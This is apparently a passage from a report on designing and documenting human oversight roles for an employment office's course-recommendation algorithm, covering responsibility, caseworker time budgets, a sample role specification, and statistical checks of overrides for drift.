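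The group also proposes showing overseers example cases in which the strategic decision maker would expect an override. This is a good way to convey values that are hard to define. Pairs of cases that differ in a single fact would probably teach the most. For example, two applicants with the same score might both miss an interview, one because the bus was cancelled and the other for no stated reason. The director could explain whether the difference matters to her. In some examples, following the recommendation should be right, or caseworkers may learn that a good overseer always finds something to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises training with recommendations that are known to be wrong, which would also give caseworkers practice at noticing errors.

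Finally, caseworkers need to know what their colleagues are doing. In the earlier example, neither North nor South could see the office-wide gap from its own figures. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing all overseers running statistics on decisions, along with advice on how to use them. The advice is essential because caseworkers who each try to close a gap can together overcorrect. Suppose the disadvantaged group is 20 courses short halfway through the month. If each of the 20 caseworkers responds by giving that group three extra courses, it ends up 40 over.

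Even one extra course per caseworker would be a problem, because somebody would be getting it based on their group. That may be unlawful, and the instruction leaves that decision to the director. Caseworkers can respond to the figure by rechecking their own refusals in that group to make sure each has a permitted ground. If a gap remains, the director has to decide what to do.

The figure should cover the whole office. If the true rate is 40% and one caseworker sees 25 applicants from the disadvantaged group a month, chance would typically move that caseworker's rate by about 10 percentage points either way (the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 25). Across all 500 members of the group, the typical variation is about 2 points.

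### Research on unclear roles

Robert Kahn and colleagues introduced the term "role ambiguity" in 1964 to describe unclear jobs. According to the review *Role Ambiguity*, they held that people need to know what others expect of them, which activities would meet those expectations, and what will happen if they succeed or fail. A caseworker can't learn any of these things from the vague instruction.

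Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) developed questionnaires to measure role ambiguity and role conflict (incompatible demands). *Role Stress*, a summary by QIC-WD, a centre for the child-welfare workforce, gives sample items, including "I know what my responsibilities are" for ambiguity and "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people" for conflict.

Three main meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, cover how ambiguity relates to job performance: *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985), *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited* (Tubre and Collins, 2000), and *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008). The table gives their correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one.

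| Meta-analysis | Overall | Self-rated performance | Rated by supervisors or others | Objective measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Schuler | – | −0.37 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Tubre and Collins | −0.21 | – | – | – |
| Gilboa and colleagues | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.19 | −0.17 |

People who find their role unclear perform somewhat worse, but the relationship is weakest when performance is measured objectively. A correlation of −0.17 corresponds to about 3% of the variation in performance. Self-ratings may exaggerate the relationship because the same person reports both ambiguity and performance. The results also differ between workplaces. Gilboa and colleagues estimate that the true overall correlation mostly lies between −0.44 and −0.04. Abramis (1994), in *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance*, called the link very weak.

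The trade press has reported larger numbers. HCAMag's *Workload isn't the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* attributes 80.7% of the decline in task performance to ambiguity, based on a meta-analysis of 515 studies. Given the correlations above, unclear roles can hardly cause four fifths of all poor work. The figure is more likely ambiguity's share of the decline that ambiguity, conflict and overload explain together.

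Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and people who are struggling may come to see their role as unclear. *A Field Experiment Testing Supervisory Role Clarification* (Schaubroeck, Ganster and colleagues, 1993) avoided that problem by randomly assigning workers in a university's business services either to a thorough discussion of their role with their supervisor or to a waiting list. The discussions appeared to reduce role ambiguity and dissatisfaction with supervisors, but had no effect on other strain, physical symptoms or time lost to illness. The experiment was about stress, so it is weak evidence on whether clearer roles lead to better decisions.

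The research applies only partly to overseers. The questionnaires measure how clear people feel their role is. A caseworker who confidently applies a cut-off of 0.6 would report no ambiguity and would still shift the office's values. A supervisor might even rate that caseworker highly for working fast. The findings give some reason to expect that a clear role helps people do their jobs, but they provide little evidence about whether it keeps group rates where the director wants them.

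Jackson and Schuler found less role ambiguity in jobs with more written rules and procedures (a correlation of −0.49) and in jobs with more autonomy (−0.39). The correlation with taking part in decisions was the strongest, at −0.55. People can apparently have clear rules and considerable freedom in the same job, and an office that lets caseworkers help write the instruction may get a clearer one.

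### How much to leave unwritten

Some good reasons for an override will always be missing from the list. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite the philosopher Paula Boddington, who asks whether people can fully articulate their most fundamental values. The director may discover that she cares about bereaved parents only when a caseworker tells her about one. A rule written before that conversation would have put the father at the back of the queue, and a caseworker who could only follow rules would have had no reason to mention him.

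There is also a moral case for discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that front-line officials have discretion partly because their work involves situations too complicated for fixed formulas and calls for a human response. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka drew on his time as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency to argue that officials have to balance efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect in each encounter, and that they cannot do this just by following a rulebook. On this view, a caseworker who only looks up permitted grounds may gradually lose the ability to notice when a person needs something those grounds don't cover.

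Neither book supports giving officials unlimited discretion. Lipsky also describes how overworked officials ration their attention and favour clients who are likely to succeed, which in an employment office would mean giving courses to people who would have found work anyway. Zacka warns that officials under pressure can become indifferent, fixate on catching cheats, or devote themselves to a few clients and neglect the rest. He sees discussing hard cases with colleagues as one protection against this. The second caseworker in point 5 of the instruction serves that purpose, though two colleagues who share a prejudice will not correct each other.

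In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist Louis Kaplow defined a rule as a law whose content is settled before people act, and a standard as one whose content is settled afterwards. "Give a course to anyone with a written job offer that depends on it" is close to a rule, and "override where appropriate" is a standard. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply each time, so rules are better suited to situations that come up often.

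Suppose 60 applicants a month have a gap in their work history because they cared for a relative. A caseworker needs 20 minutes to judge each case individually, which adds up to 20 hours a month. Writing a rule for these cases takes 40 hours of consultation, and applying it takes five minutes per case, or five hours a month. The rule saves 15 hours a month, so it makes up for the time spent writing it in less than three months. If only four such applicants came each year, the rule would save one hour a year and take 40 years to make up that time.

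Mistakes can reverse this result. If caseworkers deciding afresh get nine of the 60 cases wrong and the rule gets six wrong, the rule is more accurate and takes less time. If the rule gets 12 wrong, the director has to weigh three more wrong decisions against saving 15 hours of work. The calculation also leaves out how the official treats the person across the desk, which is what Zacka cares about most. A caseworker can apply a rule kindly, but an applicant with an unusual story may reasonably want someone who is free to act on it.

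The fictional office can therefore write rules for common situations and keep point 5 for rare ones. English public law might in any case stop a public office from closing the list completely. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for organising work between people and AI agents, says that repeated overrides may reveal unclear thresholds or missing rules. If several caseworkers use point 5 for parents with a child in hospital, the director can add a rule for that situation, so that two caseworkers no longer have to agree on each case.

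## Matching responsibility to power, knowledge and time

An overseer should answer for a result only as far as the role let them know about the problem and change the outcome. Suppose a caseworker follows a recommendation to refuse an applicant a course, and the office later learns that the applicant had a job offer that depended on it. Under the written instruction, the offer was a reason to override. The office can fairly blame the caseworker if the offer was in the file and there was time to read it, but not if the applicant never mentioned it and the caseworker had no time to ask.

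This rule covers only blame, so the office can still ask a caseworker to explain any decision, including one that went wrong for reasons nobody could have known. If caseworkers had no way of finding a fault in the algorithm, the director has to answer for it or name somebody who could have found it.

### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and sets out four conditions an overseer must meet to achieve it. The writer of a role specification can use each condition to decide what to provide.

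| Condition | What it means | What the role specification has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can do something that makes a relevant difference | A list of what they may change or stop, a way of doing it that works, and the point at which it is too late |
| Epistemic access | They know enough to see when to act and how | The facts behind the score, its known weaknesses, the grounds for an override, and time to look |
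| Self-control | They can choose an action and carry it out | Hours and a workload that let a normal person stay attentive |
| Fitting intentions | They want to do what the role is for | A clear purpose, and no targets or interests that conflict with it |

The power an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. The overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. An overseer gains no power from a stop button that doesn't work or an override that the office ignores by default.

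A badly designed job can take away even a conscientious person's self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. A director who gives caseworkers hours of nearly identical approvals creates the same problem, and stricter instructions won't solve it.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what they do in the role. The fourth affects only whether the oversight is effective. In their example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system deliberately overturns high rankings for people of colour. This person is fully responsible because they have the power, knowledge and self-control to act otherwise, but their oversight is ineffective. The account covers only moral responsibility, since legal definitions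 vary between countries and areas of law. It also allows several people to be responsible for the same thing, so a director's fault does not by itself excuse a caseworker.

Sterz and colleagues define the knowledge condition as having sufficient knowledge, which seems to excuse a caseworker who never opened the file. A sensible fix is to hold caseworkers responsible for choosing not to open the file when they had the time and means to do so, and for the foreseeable results of that choice. For this to be fair, the office has to tell caseworkers beforehand which facts it expects them to look up.

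Under these conditions, the caseworkers bear little of the blame for the gap between the two groups' course rates. Each sees about 25 members of the disadvantaged group a month and can change only those decisions. Showing them more recommendations might not help much. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, cite a study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which many people failed to notice systematic bias in a hiring algorithm's output. The director is responsible for the gap because she has the figures for the whole office and can act on them. A caseworker is still responsible for refusing someone because of their group.

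### What fits into 4.8 minutes

Each caseworker has 500 cases a month, which is 25 a day over 20 working days. If the rest of the job leaves two hours a day for these decisions, each case gets

120 minutes / 25 = 4.8 minutes.

The times below are guesses, but a real office could measure its own in a week.

| Task | Minutes | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the recommendation, the score and the main facts | 1 | Yes |
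| Compare the record with the applicant's documents | 2 | Yes |
| Read the notes from earlier appointments | 1.5 | Yes, with 18 seconds left to decide |
| Telephone the applicant with one question | 5 | No |
| Confirm a job offer with the employer | 10 | No |
| Interview the applicant | 30 | No |

In 4.8 minutes, a caseworker can notice a wrong year of birth, or a foreign diploma that is in the documents but missing from the record. They can't find out about debts, an illness or a job offer unless somebody has already written them down, although such facts are the main reason for having caseworkers. Even a caseworker who spent an entire 150-hour month reviewing cases would have only 18 minutes for each.

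In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise language, such as the phrase "human in the loop", that presents a system in the best possible light without disclosing what the human really contributes. They use the word by analogy with greenwashing. An office would come close to humanwashing if it told the public that a person reviews every decision but didn't mention the 4.8 minutes.

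The director could give each caseworker fewer cases. A caseworker with two hours a day could interview four people for 30 minutes each, or 80 people a month. To interview everyone, the office would need 125 caseworkers instead of 20.

She could also let them divide their time unequally. About 60 of each caseworker's monthly cases, or three a day, have scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where an interview is most likely to improve the decision. Three interviews take 90 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes for the other 22 people, or about 82 seconds each. That is enough time to spot an obvious mistake in the record, but it would be unfair to blame a caseworker for missing much more. A court might also regard those 22 decisions as solely automated.

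Choosing cases by score can also miss faults in the algorithm, because these can affect applicants with any score. In the earlier example, the intake form has no entry for foreign diplomas, so 80 of the 10,000 applicants each month get a wrong score, often a low one. If each caseworker used one of the three daily interviews for an applicant drawn at random, the office would interview 400 random applicants a month and could expect to include about three of the 80. The chance of missing all 80 would be only about 4%. If these interviews happen after the letters have gone out, they help future applicants more than the ones interviewed.

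Software could instead choose which cases a person reviews. Sterz and colleagues mention a hiring tool that would set aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair and leave the rest to a person. This saves time, but a caseworker can't answer for cases that the tool never shows them. Whoever approves the tool takes on responsibility for those cases.

The cheapest option is to narrow the caseworkers' duty. The specification could require them to check the record against the documents and act on relevant facts that applicants tell them, and state that they don't vouch for the score. This is honest, and it protects caseworkers from blame for things they can't check. But it doesn't help an applicant whose illness isn't in the file, so the director must either find someone else to look for such facts or admit that nobody does.

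### When the operator takes the blame

Organisations don't always assign blame according to power and knowledge. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the public blamed the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator only partly controlled. Such an operator is the "moral crumple zone" described earlier.

One of the cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's computers normally overrode any pilot action that could make it stall, or lose lift. But ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and the computers switched to a mode without that protection. One of the pilots caused a stall by pulling the nose up, and the right response to the stall was to lower it.

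The design then made the mistake harder to correct. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. At one point, two pilots moved their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

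French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated flight, so they had little practice flying by hand. US rules nevertheless make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft. Elish writes that control has been distributed while responsibility "has not scaled accordingly".

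The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. The term "moral crumple zone" can therefore be misleading if people apply it to every operator who gets blamed. Whether the blame is excessive depends on how much the operator could have known and done, which the four conditions help to establish. The pilots had the power to save the aircraft, but misleading warnings, and controls that gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing, limited their knowledge of what was happening. Panic may also have reduced their self-control.

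Elish studies how the public perceives blame, mainly in the United States, so the cases don't show that courts reach the same conclusions. Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction.

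Value drift in an employment office would probably also show up slowly, in statistics. But a newspaper story about one bereaved father who lost his place in the queue could appear within a day, and the letter telling him would have a caseworker's name on it. The director can prepare by promising that the office won't blame anyone publicly until it has checked what the caseworker could see, how long they had, and who designed the rule.

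### Three ways of including a human

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It then spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before impact. The operator got her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react.

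By then she had no real power to prevent the death. But she had been looking down for almost six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and could have seen the pedestrian if she had watched the road. Uber's software had also disabled the car's original braking system, which, Elish reports, would probably have stopped the car in time. On Sterz and colleagues' account, both the operator and people at Uber could be responsible, but the criminal liability fell on the operator.

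Chiodo and colleagues argue that arrangements like this one fail in typical ways, and they classify such arrangements using a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask a question of something outside it, called an oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, but merely being able to stop the program doesn't count.

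| Set-up | Number of real queries | Example from the office | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A duty manager can only let the system run or stop it | The person stops paying attention or lacks the courage to act |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the result | A caseworker sees the recommendation and decides | A confusing screen, bias or lack of time spoils the only human decision |
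| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without a fixed limit | Software questions the caseworker during an interview, and each answer affects the next question | Roles become unclear, people get tired, and many small answers may change little |

In the theory of computation, these three correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction. A set-up can also slip from one type to another. A caseworker who accepts every score above the cut-off and refuses every score below it has the power of an endpoint action, but does nothing the program couldn't do itself. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case this way.

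The classification is precise, but the list of failures rests on looser evidence: one team member's consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, supplemented by published research. Nobody measured how often each set-up failed. Still, developers in those meetings repeatedly described a problem as human error and concluded that it wasn't their responsibility, which is worth remembering when an office buys software.

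### Does a clear explanation obscure responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the program is doing. But it also makes it harder to say who caused the result, since every answer changes the next question and every question influences how the person thinks about the case. When the human only makes a single decision at the end, their contribution is easy to identify, but the program remains a black box. They call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility "unavoidable".

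That is too strong, because the trade-off is plausible only for programs that are opaque to begin with. They measure explainability by how often the program consults a human, but a program can be easy to understand without consulting anyone. Kentucky's risk assessment was a checklist of up to 24 points, and the judge made one decision after hearing the result. Anyone with the completed checklist could see how the officer had reached the score and that the judge had made the decision.

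The appendix by Chiodo and colleagues contains another exception. Suppose the program asks a caseworker 20 fixed yes-or-no questions. Computationally, this is equivalent to asking one question with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible answers, so it is much closer to an endpoint action than to an open-ended exchange, but a person can follow the 20 questions far more easily. If the office records the answers, it can change them one at a time, run the program again and see which ones altered the result. This makes the decision easier to explain and the caseworker's part in it easier to trace. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave such intermediate set-ups out of their main analysis, but a lot of office software could work this way.

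The argument is stronger for exchanges without a fixed list of questions. Suppose a caseworker answers that an applicant seems unmotivated, and the program therefore never asks about illness. Rerunning the program with the opposite answer would produce new questions, and nobody knows how the caseworker would have answered them. The fault could lie with the caseworker's judgment or with the designer who made the question about illness depend on that answer.

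Responsibility that is easy to assign isn't always assigned fairly, either. In the Uber case, the operator's failure was so visible that it was easy to overlook the company's choices. An office therefore gains little by keeping a system opaque just so it can point to one person's decision.

For cases where nobody can trace the cause of a harm, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British lawsuits about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had been exposed by several employers, and it was medically impossible to tell whose asbestos had made them ill. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes only for a share of the damages proportional to the time the worker had spent with them. A later law let the victim claim everything from one employer, who could then recover shares from the others. In an algorithmic decision system, poor training,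 overwork and biased data also increase the risk of harm. But liability is harder to divide there, because nobody knows how to measure a confusing screen's contribution to a bad decision as easily as time at an employer.

More interaction also takes time. Five extra questions at a minute each would take more than the whole 4.8 minutes, and rushed answers would defeat the purpose of asking.

### One person in two roles

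A caseworker who decides cases and is also expected to oversee the algorithm has to judge from the outside a process they are part of. Baum and Laux see some benefit in combining the roles, because someone who uses a system every day knows it well. But the combination can compromise the critical distance that oversight needs. A caseworker who has followed 480 recommendations this month can hardly report that the score is unreliable without casting doubt on their own decisions.

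The two roles can also have conflicting aims. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a personnel manager must invite only the best candidates to interviews and also prevent unfairness. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't do both jobs properly. In the office, a caseworker whose supervisor counts finished cases has a similar reason not to look for faults.

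When one person has to fill both roles, Baum and Laux propose two remedies. One is to add oversight at other levels. Caseworkers would still watch individual decisions, while someone independent of them would look for patterns across the office and a third person would check whether the office was meeting its legal duties. The fictional office could appoint an analyst who decides no cases and reports directly to the director. The analyst wouldn't notice that one applicant's illness was missing from the file, so the caseworkers' oversight would still be needed.

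The other remedy is to design the system to show where the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. For instance, a colleague could decide ten of each caseworker's cases a month without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. At 30 minutes each, this would take five of the 40 hours a month that a caseworker has for these decisions. Hiding the recommendation is important because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, people who see a score first tend to notice information that fits it. The algorithm would make a poor benchmark, since caseworkers who got a message every time they disagreed with it might learn to agree.

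A disagreement between two caseworkers doesn't show which one is right, and two people with the same habits may make the same mistake. Baum and Laux concede that neither remedy fully removes the tension.

### Protecting people who override or stop the system

Fear of punishment can undo all of this, as in the earlier example of an office that blamed caseworkers far more for a bad override than for following a bad recommendation. According to Sterz and colleagues, accountability can make overseers more attentive, but those who have to file a report after an override may avoid overriding if they think they couldn't explain it well.

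The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) protects some overseers at companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps. According to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), it requires that qualified staff monitor and regularly evaluate the automated systems, and gives these staff special protection from adverse treatment. *Platform Work Directive*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, mentions protection against dismissal for people who have to carry out the human review. An employment service isn't a labour platform, so the fictional office would have to write similar protections into its own role specification.

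The promise has to cover overrides that turn out badly. For example, if an applicant with a score of 0.33 does well in an interview that is right 70% of the time, the estimated chance that they will benefit from the course rises to about 0.53. This is above the director's cut-off of 0.4, so the caseworker should give them the course, even though nearly half of such applicants won't benefit. An office that judged overrides one at a time by their results would punish caseworkers for following its instructions. It should instead ask whether each decision to override or follow a recommendation was reasonable given what the caseworker knew.

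Stopping the system needs even more protection, because a correct decision to stop will often look like a false alarm. Suppose the duty manager thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious fault. If there is one, leaving the system on for another day causes 150 more wrong decisions than switching it off. If there isn't, switching it off causes ten more, because caseworkers have to decide without scores. On average, stopping the system avoids 0.2 × 150 = 30 wrong decisions and causes 0.8 × 10 = 8. The manager should therefore stop it, even though four out of five such stops will prove unnecessary.

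The protection shouldn't cover overrides on forbidden grounds, such as citizenship, or someone who never looked at the file. It also shouldn't reward people simply for overriding, because, as Sterz and colleagues note, people in badly designed jobs may overturn outputs just to feel needed.

Formal protection is hardest to enforce where nobody has to give a reason for treating someone badly. For example, a manager annoyed by a caseworker's overrides can let the caseworker's temporary contract run out without mentioning the overrides. The office could have someone who doesn't manage the caseworker's daily output decide on contracts, and let the caseworker request a review by someone outside the director's line of command.

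## Recording the role and checking it for drift

A caseworker can rely on a promise of protection, or on any other part of the role, only if the office has written it down. The director can also use the written record later to check the decisions against the role. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for such a record.

### The template and its trials

The template has three parts.

| Part | What to write down |
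|---|---|
| Task layer | The task, the AI system, the people who use it, and the organisation around them |
| Oversight layer | The purpose of the oversight, any tools that support it, the overseers and their authority, and the reporting lines |
| Process | What the overseers monitor, how they assess risk, how they decide, and what they then do |

An organisation fills in the last two parts separately for up to three levels: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In the fictional office, the caseworkers, the analyst and the legal officer would handle these levels respectively. The entries describe roles, so one person can appear in several entries.

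Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the diagnosis of head scans. In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions, and software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is usable, a technician monitors the results for whole groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem concerns fairness.

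Writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk of diffused responsibility, in which two of the designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues don't say which two, but the completed form suggests how this could happen. Both the technician and the compliance officers may stop the software, and each is supposed to warn the other. If scores for non-native speakers fell, the technician could report it and wait for the compliance officers to judge whether the scoring was unfair, while the officers waited to hear whether it was a technical fault.

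Under the same form, all overseers should intervene according to their training, their duties and "their own discretion". This is hardly clearer than the vague instruction to use professional judgment, so an office can fill in every entry without telling its overseers when to depart from a recommendation. The form for air traffic control is more specific about what controllers can do, from accepting a recommendation to switching off a function, but less specific about when they should choose each option.

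These trials show that people who know a field can complete the template and notice problems as they do so, but not that using the template leads to better decisions. Members of the team that designed the template filled in the forms, and nobody compared organisations that used it with others that did not.

### A role specification for the fictional office

The specification below covers the caseworkers. It uses most of the template's entries and adds separate ones for blame, protection and changes to the role.

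*Role of caseworkers in decisions about training courses. Version 1, valid from 1 March. Next review: 1 September.*

| Entry | Specification |
|---|---|
| Aims | As many people as possible in jobs that last six months, and equal course rates for both groups. |
| System | It estimates the chance that a course will lead to such a job, using age, education, previous jobs and time out of work. It recommends a course from 0.4 upwards. It doesn't use debts, illness or job offers, and it can miss foreign diplomas. |
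| Your purpose | Change a recommendation when you know something relevant that the score leaves out. Explain decisions to applicants. If you can't do both, correcting comes first. |
| Your authority | Nothing takes effect until you decide. You may award a course at any score. To refuse one at a score above 0.6, you need a second caseworker's agreement. |
| Grounds for override | A new fact about the applicant, an error in the record, or a plainly wrong result if a second caseworker agrees. Never citizenship, race or marital status, and never disagreement with the cut-off or the aims. |
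| Problems | Faults in the score go to the designers the same day. Objections to the policy go to the director, who answers within two weeks. If a decision looks unlawful or would do serious unforeseen harm, hold it and ask the legal officer, who answers within two working days. If the system fails, call the duty manager, who can stop it at once. |
| Time | Two hours a day for 25 cases: two interviews with people who score between 0.4 and 0.6, one with somebody drawn at random, and a check of the record for the other 22. Five extra hours a month to decide ten of a colleague's cases without seeing the recommendation. |
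| Information | The reason for the cut-off, the known weaknesses of the score, and the whole office's course rates for both groups. |
| Records | For every override, the ground and what you saw or heard. For one in 50 of the recommendations you follow, a sentence on why. |
| What you answer for | Checking the record against the documents, acting on relevant facts you find or hear, and keeping to the grounds. You don't answer for faults in the score or for the gap between groups. |
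| Protection | You face no penalty for a decision that was reasonable given what you knew, whether you overrode or followed. Your line manager doesn't decide on your contract. |
| Checks | An analyst who decides no cases compares recommendations with decisions every month and reports to the director. |
| Changes | Only the director may change this document, after caseworkers have commented. |

The rule for scores above 0.6 exists because a caseworker who is stricter than the director can do harm by refusing people with fairly high scores. The entry on caseworkers' time is the one the office will least want to publish, because it shows how little attention most applicants get. But leaving it out would make the caseworkers' duties look larger than they are.

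The analyst, the duty manager and the legal officer each need their own page. To avoid the problem from the hiring example, the pages should list who receives a warning and who has to act on it.

### Testing the logs for a lean

To check for drift, the office has to log every case, including those where the caseworker followed the recommendation. Each entry has to include the score, the recommendation, the decision, who made it, any reason they gave, and the versions of the algorithm and the role specification in force that day. The analyst also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the office needs a lawful basis for using that information.

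For each group, the analyst starts with the rate the director intended, the rate the algorithm recommended and the rate at which applicants got courses. If a software update lowered the algorithm's recommended rate for the disadvantaged group to 34% and caseworkers followed its recommendations, the group would lose as many courses as it would through overrides, but a check of overrides alone would not detect the loss.

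Suppose the algorithm still recommends courses at the intended rate, and the log for one month looks like this:

| | Disadvantaged group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | 500 | 9,500 |
| Courses recommended | 200 (40%) | 3,800 (40%) |
| Withdrawn by caseworkers | 45 | 200 |
| Added by caseworkers | 15 | 200 |
| Courses given | 170 (34%) | 3,800 (40%) |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the cases where the recommendation and the decision differ. For the disadvantaged group it gives

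(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15.

If each override were equally likely to add or withdraw a course, the result would exceed 3.84 in about one month out of 20 and reach 15 in about one month out of 9,000. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A rough 95% range for the size of the fall is 3 to 9 percentage points.

Interpreting this result requires the other group's figures. If that group's rate had also fallen to 34%, the test would still give 15 for the disadvantaged group, but caseworkers would have become stricter with everybody. In this case, only the disadvantaged group lost courses. Caseworkers also overrode 12% of the recommendations for that group, compared with about 4% for the other. They may be scrutinising its members more closely, or the algorithm may have less information about them.

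Repeating the test creates false alarms. An office that checked ten groups every month and reacted to any result above 3.84 could expect about six false alarms a year even if nothing was wrong. Raising the threshold to 10.8, which results exceed by chance about once in 1,000 tests, would reduce this to roughly one every eight years.

A small, steady lean can also stay below the threshold month after month. With eight withdrawals and four additions a month, the monthly result is 16/12, or about 1.3. After a year at that rate, the totals are 96 and 48, and the result is 48²/144, or 16. The analyst should test the running total as well as each month.

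The test assumes that the overrides are independent. If one caseworker made 20 of the 45 withdrawals out of the same habit, the evidence that the whole office leans one way is weaker than the number 15 suggests.

### Reading the reasons

A lean is not necessarily a fault, because caseworkers may have had good grounds for every withdrawal. The analyst has to read the reasons, which takes five hours for 60 overrides at five minutes each. The 45 withdrawals might turn out like this:

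| Recorded reason | Cases | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant has just found a lasting job | 14 | Nothing; this is what caseworkers are for |
| The applicant already has the certificate that the course leads to | 8 | Designers correct the way the system records certificates |
| The applicant has no childcare during course hours | 12 | The director considers other course hours |
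| "Unlikely to finish", with no supporting fact | 11 | Caseworkers reconsider these cases, and the director explains the grounds again |

Only the last 11 withdrawals clearly break the instruction. Without those withdrawals, the group would have received 181 courses, a rate of 36.2%. The remaining gap of nearly four points is not value drift as defined here, because the caseworkers used a right that the director had given them. But the director still doesn't have the equal rates she wanted, and only she can decide whether to pay for evening courses or accept the gap.

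The analyst should also check how caseworkers treated the same fact in the other group. If parents there kept their courses despite having no childcare, the 12 withdrawals seem much harder to justify. The reason a caseworker writes down may not be the real one, and when a caseworker should have overridden the system but didn't, there is no written reason to check.

The director can learn little about any single caseworker from these figures. Each caseworker sees about 25 members of the disadvantaged group a month and makes about three overrides among them. All three would go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so three withdrawals in a month would be weak evidence of a lean. Over a year, a caseworker with the office's average lean would make 27 withdrawals and nine additions, for a result of 18²/36, or 9, which chance would produce less than once in 300 years. The office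 can therefore check itself monthly but should judge individuals over a year or more. Even then, with 20 caseworkers and a threshold of 3.84, an average of one a year would exceed the threshold by chance.

### Inferring an overseer's values

Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest inferring an overseer's values from their decisions, comparing the inferred values with the intended ones, and using any difference to instruct the overseer better. Suppose a caseworker gives courses to nearly everyone with a score above 0.6 and to almost nobody below it. The cut-off formula implies that this caseworker treats a needless course as 1.5 times as bad as one wrongly withheld. The director holds the reverse view, so the two can now discuss how they weigh these errors.

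The calculation assumes that the caseworker accepts the scores. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* describes how different combinations of preferences and mistaken beliefs can produce the same level of discrimination. One caseworker might require a chance of 0.5 instead of 0.4 for applicants from the disadvantaged group. Another might apply 0.4 to everyone but underestimate the chance of each applicant from that group by 0.1. Both would refuse the same people. The second may only need to see how such applicants did on past courses, while the first needs to hear that the office doesn't allow a separate cut-off.

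Private information makes the problem harder. Rambachan (2022) proves in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that, without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions is consistent with some preferences or some private information. A judge who seems to release the wrong people may have learned something in court or may care about something other than the risk.

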